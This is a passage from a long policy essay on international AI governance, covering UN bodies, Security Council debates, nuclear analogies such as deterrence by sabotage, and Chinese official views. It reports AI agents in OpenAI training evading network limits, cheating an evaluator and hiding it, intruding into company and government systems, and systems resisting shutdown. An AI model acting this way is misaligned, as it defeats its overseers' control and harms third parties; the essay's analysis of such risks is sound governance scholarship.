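Guterres's advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024 with a different grievance, that many countries were left out of AI governance. Its members found that seven rich countries belonged to all seven leading initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none. They feared that a handful of states and companies would make the rules and keep the benefits. They recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills. They did not recommend an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the idea open.

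This agenda mostly treats AI as a tool, because the harm it addresses is lack of access to AI. A health minister whose country has no data centre and few engineers has an obvious reason to worry about access and a much less obvious one to worry about AI systems escaping their makers' control. But the country would still suffer if a system did escape, and would have had no say in the precautions.

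The General Assembly created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The two leading AI powers reacted in opposite ways the next month. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI.

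In February 2026, India hosted a summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley. The word "safety" was no longer in the name, and the event was called the "AI Impact Summit", with the motto of people, planet and progress. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits through voluntary schemes. Human control still came up, but chiefly because the UN secretary-general, Guterres, raised it. He told the delegates that the new scientific panel would help to "make human control a technical reality", and asked for "less hype, less fear" and more evidence, as SpaceDaily reported.

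The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members that month over American objections. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa became its chairs. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report. The panel found no guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw. It was also concerned with who owns the technology, and estimated that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026).

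UN News (2026) announced that the Dialogue's first full session would be held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding decisions. The panel may write only about the non-military domain and may not prescribe policy. The UN therefore discusses autonomous weapons and misaligned AI in separate forums, although an army might well buy the same model that a laboratory had trouble controlling.

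### From "issues of control" to an actual case

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

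The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This is a lower bar than the one in the safety survey that Bengio also led, since a system that staff could stop only some of the time would qualify. The panel draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not forecast a severe loss of control.

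Two days later the Security Council met to discuss the subject, with France presiding. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

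The speeches differed a good deal from those of 2023. According to Shang and Tan's Chinese report of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), France's foreign minister said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Britain's foreign secretary asked for transparency from companies and better defences against AI accidents. Russia's delegate, whose predecessor had called the link between AI and security artificial, now said that reducing the risk begins with human control over what AI does, and he wanted each state to choose its own controls. Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and the Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

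As in the Geneva weapons talks, the dispute was less about human control than about outside standards. In 2023 Mozambique had made a treaty conditional on credible evidence of an existential risk. The panel's brief presents evidence of misaligned behaviour in a real system. This is much weaker than the evidence Mozambique asked for, but more than any government had at Bletchley.

### Whose harms come first

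Critics objected to this diplomacy from the start. Before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred civil society groups and experts complained to Sunak that it shut out the workers and communities AI already affected most. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, made a related point in London on the summit's first day, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

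British spending partly supports the complaint. In October 2023, a few months after allocating £100 million to the frontier taskforce, the government offered £400,000 in a competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because regulators that deal with discrimination have their own budgets, but it's a fair indication of what interested ministers more.

Critics also think that describing AI as an actor benefits the companies that build it. In their view, it makes a firm whose system could threaten mankind look like a good investment, and it lets a firm blame its "agent" for breaking into a computer. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) apply this argument to the panel's brief on OpenAI in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because its makers gave it a fixed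 goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weakly enforced. They object to saying that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's benefit, and they want governments to rely on corporate liability rather than contested forecasts of catastrophe. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already made a similar criticism of the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it.

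They are right about responsibility and, I think the record suggests, wrong about misalignment.

Agents that pursue their goal by forbidden means are misaligned, so Tucker and colleagues come close to describing the misalignment they deny. OpenAI is still responsible, because it chose the training, the test and the network. The panel agrees in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, which attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Liability would give companies a strong reason to prevent such incidents, but their engineers would still have to work out how.

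Guterres had given the usual reply to the wider complaint in July 2023, when he told the Council that the best approach would address existing challenges while building the capacity to respond to future risks. The panel is an attempt to do both. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains in the panel's July report, including human rights, child safety and the economy as well as security and reliability. Many of the remedies also overlap. Independent testing would help both a patient whom an algorithm has wrongly refused treatment and a company that an AI agent might attack. UNRIC's *AI explained* notes that developers still carry out many safety assessments themselves.

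The reply is weaker where the two agendas conflict. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for wider use of open-source AI and criticised anthropomorphic framing, even though AI agents had broken into his own company. His business depends on open models, but many governments without AI companies want the same thing. At the same meeting, Bengio named concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control as the three main threats. Open release eases the first but may aggravate the other two, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

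## Nuclear precedents for governing AI, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 many of the executives and statesmen who wanted governments to control AI jointly looked to nuclear weapons as a precedent. Such bitter rivals had never accepted limits on any other technology they both wanted. But the nuclear age produced several arrangements, and applying them to AI would require very different things of a government or an AI company.

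The boldest precedent was the Baruch Plan. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would hand over its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, under which Moscow would have had to admit inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. A similar plan for AI would give one international body the sole right to build the most powerful systems.

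The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear power, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It can report a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. An AI version would inspect laboratories and data centres without changing who owns them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other signatories renounced the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Bove reported that Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, suggested in January 2023 that AI might get a similar framework if people came to see it as a comparable danger.

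Washington and Moscow also limited each other directly. In 1972 they capped their missile launchers and restricted missile defences, and in 1987 they agreed to abolish a class of missiles. They counted each other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the counting. But the nuclear powers were abandoning much of this arms control just as people were recommending it for AI. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish foreign-policy institute FIIA, points out that the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in the last agreement on long-range weapons in 2023.

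### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect its systems, demand audits and restrict their release. Companies could build weaker models without this oversight. António Guterres said in June that he liked the idea of such an agency but that only governments could create it. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), which rejected the atomic model, reported that by July he was calling for a global AI watchdog.

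*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects scholars' objections to using nuclear governance as a model for AI: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, private companies lead the field, and no event has united governments as Hiroshima did. Iraq illustrates the enforcement problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had run a secret weapons programme while passing regular IAEA inspections, which covered only the sites it had declared.

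The inspectors OpenAI's founders proposed would also have to assess AI systems that may behave better during an inspection, a problem the IAEA has never had with uranium. The agency could still do some good by counting chips and reading safety plans.

### Kissinger and Allison's lessons

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) wanted to use nuclear history more selectively. They dismissed a six-month pause, the abolition of advanced AI and a global regulator as repeats of nuclear-era proposals, which had failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

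That is a little too strong. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, while Kissinger was his national security adviser. The example has limits, since Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the 1972 ban. But it shows that a great power can give up a weapon if its leaders conclude they don't need it.

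Kissinger and Allison saw three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Companies, not governments, lead in AI. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it the way they count warheads. And it is spreading too fast for long negotiations. They wanted restraints in place before "machines begin to set their own objectives", which some experts then expected within five years. This warning treats AI as an entity, but most of the other dangers they describe involve people misusing a tool, such as a small group using AI to make a virus.

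Kissinger and Allison advised Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately when they met in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how he kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Although Kissinger and Allison had dismissed the idea of a global body, they proposed an international agency comparable to the IAEA for the longer run, after the two AI powers had reached their own agreement.

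Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and the Lima statement on nuclear decisions followed. The article may have helped, as Kissinger had met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, but officials on both sides had their own reasons to talk.

The history in *The Path to AI Arms Control* is less encouraging than its conclusion. Washington and Moscow took 27 years after Hiroshima to cap their launchers, and did so once each could destroy the other. Kissinger and Allison say that AI leaves no time for such a process, and they identify nothing in AI that yet makes both powers equally vulnerable. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* adds that Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while using export controls to keep advanced chips from China. The Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation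 Treaty in 1968 as a nuclear power with an interest in limiting who else had the weapons, whereas the export controls treat China as one of the countries to be denied the technology. In *National Insecurity of AI*, a year after his paper with Kissinger, Allison (2024) still recommended nuclear history as the best guide.

### A stability board instead of inspectors

Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who then headed Inflection AI, thought the nuclear comparison "looks ever more out of date". AI is far easier to steal and copy than a bomb, and companies control it. Chip controls might keep a country from training the best models, but running a trained model takes far fewer chips, so the controls do little to stop it from spreading. Bremmer and Suleyman noted that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched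 it with models less than a sixtieth of its size.

Bremmer and Suleyman turned to financial regulation instead. After the 2008 crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board, where central bankers and regulators identify weaknesses that could bring down the banking system, then coordinate a response. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board that would do the same for AI and could order the removal of an extremely dangerous model from the internet. A scientific panel like the UN's climate panel would establish the facts. For the rivalry between the United States and China, which would be managed separately, they returned to arms control, with monitoring of chips and data centres.

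They also wanted AI companies to attend summits and sign agreements alongside states, though governments would keep the final say. Suleyman ran such a company, but the argument does not depend on that, because a treaty that the companies ignore would achieve little. They wrote that AI is "not just another tool or weapon", but the new actors that worried them most were the companies. They described an AI that improves and copies itself beyond human control as a more distant and "admittedly speculative" danger.

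The Financial Stability Board is a poor model for the problem they describe. They argue that one breakout system could cause untold damage, so AI rules must be watertight everywhere. The board's standards are not legally binding, and countries adopt them late or in part. Banking can tolerate this because a central bank can rescue a failing bank with a loan, but no comparable remedy exists once criminals have copied an AI model.

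### How deterrence by sabotage should work

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the most elaborate use of a nuclear idea for AI so far. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. Eric Schmidt had told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021 that America should get to superhuman AI first, but *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that a bid to get there alone would provoke an attack. It based a policy on such sabotage, which the *Genesis* extract had described as a danger.

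"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) describes a policy of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat everyone else's, including their nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the system and harm its rivals as well as itself. Rivals would fear for their survival either way, so they would have reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. They could do so because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security. The risk of sabotage should make a government hesitate to start such a project.

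The threat escalates in steps. A rival would begin with spying and then covertly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps give the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like this already exists, because states can already do these things to each other. To make it stable, governments would have to explain the steps in advance, build data centres away from cities, let others see enough of what happens inside them, and leave them open to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the same arrangement as a possible default and reduces the conditions to two: each side must be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it.

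MAIM appeals both to people who see AI as a tool and to people who see it as an entity. A general who sees only a tool will want to stop a rival from getting a decisive one, and a safety researcher will want to stop anyone from building an entity that nobody controls. Its proponents use both descriptions. Their FAQ calls AI systems "tools", while Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later wrote that superintelligence "would not be a mere tool".

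Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts. The other two are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals, and strengthening American industry, including its supply of chips. These two drew less criticism, and Wildeford and Delaney explicitly supported them in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

### The critics and their answers

Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, which everyone in the Cold War knew would trigger retaliation. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks's proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line would come too late. A model that programs well also helps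 with AI research, so ordinary progress leads up to the line with no obvious break. MIRI adds that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down the grid. This is a fair answer to the objection about vagueness, but a weaker one to the objection about visibility. A grid failure is obvious, whereas a foreign government may not notice that the researchers in a laboratory have stopped making the decisions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its main objection.

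Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of attack would persuade rivals to accept inspectors. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to attack, but gets them only by threatening to attack over something it can't yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to provide this information at first, which seems plausible while laboratories are so easy to penetrate.

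MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay an AI project. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and by MIRI's figures the Stuxnet worm probably reached only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Even the higher estimate of a fifth was far from enough to stop Iran. In the war games that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if laboratories learn to resist covert attacks, the only threat left is a missile strike, and the arrangement becomes dangerously unstable.

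Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone would fire that missile, because training a model is normal business and bombing a data centre is an act of war, possibly a nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and compare their idea to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons. A better comparison is China before its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States considered attacking the Chinese facilities and decided against it, and it had earlier let the Soviet Union build a bomb without attacking. Both cases count against the premise that no superpower would stand by, although superintelligence might look more frightening than a rival's first bomb.

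In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If so, the state may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined state towards slower and less risky methods, and that defending against sabotage would use up money it needs for research. Their reply would be stronger if it added that a government that stops short of a recursion keeps its ordinary AI industry, which it would also lose in a campaign against its data centres.

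Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that MAIM has to resemble its Cold War namesake. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of prevention, so MAIM doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike or certainty about who attacked. They are right that several of Wildeford and Delaney's tests don't apply, but Cold War strategists worried most about prevention. A leader who must strike before a rival completes its project has to act on incomplete intelligence, and a late decision may be useless.

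Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, keep the Cold War model but draw the opposite lesson, that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks. Stability between Washington and Moscow depended on the fact that neither side could defend its cities or find the other's missile submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues model data centres on the vulnerable cities, while Frelinger and Mueller model them on the submarines, which could survive an attack.

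MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Spies and satellites could watch for that far more easily. It would mean giving up advanced AI and its benefits for the time being, which no major government had offered to do.

### Uranium and chips

Nearly all these plans require something that inspectors can count. Most propose counting chips, because inspectors can't count ideas or lines of code. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track where each advanced AI chip is, as they would with enriched uranium.

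| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous quantity | The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No fixed number, and better methods keep lowering it |
| Detection | Radiation, and traces that inspectors can swab from a wall | No radiation, but large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat |
| Supply | Mines, reactors and enrichment plants in many countries | A few companies dominate the hardest steps |
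| Civilian or dangerous? | Most reactor fuel is below 5 percent enriched, weapons uranium about 90 | The same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons programme |
| Theft | Someone must carry the material away | Someone can copy the trained model and leave the chips where they are |

The nuclear comparison fits chips better on supply than on nearly anything else, since a government that controls a few factories and their machines can influence who gets chips. Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who argue for governing AI through computing power, think the comparison has limits. They note that chips emit no radiation and that a released model has no nuclear equivalent. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen model can be copied and run wherever the thief finds enough chips.

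Verification could still be feasible. A 2023 study by Baker, which Hatz summarises, concludes that if governments focus on hardware and prepare the methods early, the difficulties might be reduced to roughly the level that inspectors handled with nuclear arms. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground. Inspectors could learn this way that a country is training a large system, but not whether the system is aligned, so a treaty on chips might allow more time for alignment research but could not replace it.

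### What people use the analogy for

By 2025 there were enough of these proposals to review. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that draw on nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. She found 43 and sorted them by subject: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

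The usual objection to nuclear analogies is that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues against comparisons with the Manhattan Project because AI has no clear endpoint like a bomb or a moon landing. Hatz's central finding is that many authors use the analogy for purposes that don't require the two to be closely similar. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with deterrence. Others look for warnings, as Boudreaux and colleagues do when they conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Other authors cite the plan because it makes radical ideas discussable. They reason that if an American president once offered to give up the bomb, a proposal for international control of computing power is not absurd.

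The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project and drew a warning about AI alignment. He argued against leaving safety work until just before someone builds a very powerful system. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he expects the main ideas to leak and rivals to stay close behind, which would leave the leader little time to make its system safe.

Hatz's finding is convincing about scholars, but we can infer less from it about politicians. She excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely, and those that make no recommendations, so her sample favours people who found the comparison useful. A minister who calls for "an IAEA for AI" in a speech probably does mean that AI and nuclear technology are alike.

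### An illustration: when both sides fear the race

Strategists inherited game theory from the Cold War. Its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, came out of RAND in the 1950s, and RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies it to the AI race. In the table below, two governments each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, and the numbers show the result for one of them. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. In the last two columns, *q* is the probability that any race, by one side or both, ends in a loss of control, which is worth −10 to each government.

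| Own choice | Other side | No risk | Risk *q* | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Restrains | 4 | 4 − 14*q* | 2.6 |
| Restrain | Races | 0 | −10*q* | −1 |
| Race | Races | 1 | 1 − 11*q* | −0.1 |

Without the risk, racing is always better for each side. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both holding back. Each side would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs enforcement.

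With the risk, a government that races alone gets 4 with probability 1 − *q* and −10 with probability *q*, which comes to 4 − 14*q*. This is less than 3 once *q* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above that level, restraint is the best answer to restraint, and neither side wants to cheat. But racing is still the best answer to racing, because a government that holds back while its rival races bears the danger without any chance of the prize. (This assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If one racer brings a 10 percent risk and two bring more than about 18, restraint is better even against a racer.)

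The problem is then mutual assurance more than enforcement, because each government would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. It should hold back if the probability that the other side will too is greater than (1 − *q*)/(13*q*), where *q* is the risk. It has to be at least 69 percent sure of the other side when the risk is 10 percent, but only 31 percent sure when the risk is 20 percent.

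Much therefore depends on what each side believes about *q*, so the tool and entity framings have practical consequences. An official who thinks of AI as an obedient tool sets *q* near zero and sees a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one government puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 20. The first will race, since racing yields 3.72 and keeping an agreement yields 3. The second would have kept an agreement, but once the first races, it does better by racing too, even though it expects a loss.

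MAIM is meant to change the payoffs by making a lone racer fail. If sabotage succeeds often enough, racing alone is worth less than 3, whatever anyone believes about *q*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. His approach fits the version of the game in which both sides take the risk seriously. Shared testing and joint work by scientists could help in that version by bringing the two sides' estimates of *q* closer together.

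If alignment research halved the risk in this game from 10 percent to 5, the value of racing alone would rise from 2.6 to 3.3, and each government would again be tempted to cheat. Hatz describes a similar result from a model by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can increase the total danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

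## How Chinese officials and strategists described AI, 2017 to mid-2026

Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of mutual assurance depends partly on how seriously Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody outside the leadership knows their private estimates, but officials have published a good deal on the subject since 2017. These documents differ in authority. A plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, directs ministries and funding. A foreign ministry paper mostly sets out what Beijing would like other governments to do, and a standards committee's framework provides guidance for companies and regulators. Retired diplomats and scientists speak more freely at conferences abroad, but they can't commit the government.

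### AI as national strength

On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which calls AI "a new focus of international competition" in DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

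Apart from the socialist vocabulary, this resembles what the National Security Commission on AI told Congress four years later. But the Chinese planners also wanted to use AI to govern at home, where they expected it to detect shifts in public psychology early and play an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". They listed lost jobs, invasions of privacy and challenges to international norms among AI's risks, and promised to keep its development "safe, reliable, and controllable". They also wanted countries to study "robot alienation" together, but didn't say whether this meant robots turning against people or something milder.

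The National People's Congress adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. The drafters want AI in factories, clinics, schools and government offices. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, also includes the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), points out that the Chinese phrase can mean AGI or merely AI with general uses. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Beijing has entered a race to AGI. The plan's military aims are less ambiguous. Janes reports that the armed forces are to give priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems.

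According to the newsletter, the plan contains much more on safety than the previous one, including algorithm registration, security assessments and preparations for AI emergencies. But the only dangers the drafters named were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Although general wording makes sense in a document that has to last five years, the drafters left out the danger of AI escaping human control, which worried some people in Beijing.

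### What Beijing asked of other countries

In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented the country's first proposal for regulating military AI, Xinhua (2021) reported from Geneva. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that AI weapons "must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. A weapon that people could switch off would meet these requirements and also fall outside China's narrow 2018 definition of autonomous weapons.

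The ministry also asked governments to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and never to use AI as "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". The United States had the most to give up under such a rule. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, interprets the ministry's paper as China's attempt to look like a responsible power.

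President Xi Jinping announced a broader programme, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" in a paragraph on testing and traceability, but much more of the text concerns the rights of states. Beijing argued that every country, whatever its "social system", should have an equal right to develop AI, and that companies selling AI abroad should obey local law, which in China includes censorship law. It opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a year after Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips. It also supported talks on a new AI institution within the United Nations.

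By July 2025 the foreign ministry's programme no longer mentioned human control, except through the general word "controllability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good" and lists safety tenth among its thirteen points. In most of the others, the ministry promises or requests data centres, open-source software, training and shared data, especially for poorer countries. A further plan in July 2026 had similar aims, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Many governments without an AI industry want to hear this message, which treats AI almost entirely as a tool that too few countries have.

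### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The clearest official statement of the entity framing comes from TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and "attempt to seize control from humans". The governments at Bletchley had written only of "issues of control".

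TC260 put this warning at the end of its list of risks, under ethics, after discrimination and threats to the "traditional social order". The committee matched each risk with a technical countermeasure, but for this one it asked only that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help if software failed in a power station, but not in detecting that a model had begun to seek power. The committee also told developers to find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", but in a passage about bias and values.

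The second version, of September 2025, goes further, warning that sudden leaps in intelligence could leave AI "vying with humanity for control" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, China Daily). It adds preventing loss of control to the governing principles. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a new appendix requires that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers are also to test regularly whether a model might escape control.

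The tests are probably more useful than the switch, which is little help once a system has copied itself elsewhere, a danger TC260 describes. The committee's emphasis on self-awareness is less useful, because a regulator who waited for signs of it could easily miss a dangerous system that had none.

### Diplomats, scientists and other advisers

Ambassador Zhang Jun was speaking for his government when he compared AI to a runaway horse at the Security Council in 2023. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London, no longer speaks for the government. She now works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is the best-known Chinese voice on AI safety abroad. In February 2025 she told a panel in Paris that China and the United States could always find a way to control the machine if they worked together, but she feared that if they could not get along, "the probability of the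 machine winning will be high", as the South China Morning Post reported. She described the two countries as potential allies against a third party, a stronger version of the entity framing than anything in the foreign ministry's papers.

But Fu agreed with Western safety researchers only in part. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes her poking fun at Yoshua Bengio's safety survey while he sat beside her. In an article that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) complained that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". She wanted more cooperation from Washington to make AI safer, and Beijing also wanted that cooperation for other reasons.

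Fu and Bengio also disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* records her argument that openness helps people find and fix flaws, and that the secrecy of some large companies worried her more. Bengio agreed that openness helps people find flaws but replied that bad actors could misuse open models. Seven months later the official committee TC260 sounded more like Bengio than Fu when it warned that such models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

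Chinese scientists have been more specific than officials. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The following March, a larger group that included Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing and proposed red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers about whether it could do these things. No Chinese official document has adopted the spending target. Some of the same concerns appear in TC260's papers, but who influenced whom is hard to establish, because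 a few weeks before the Beijing meeting the committee had already warned chatbot providers about AI that deceives people or copies itself.

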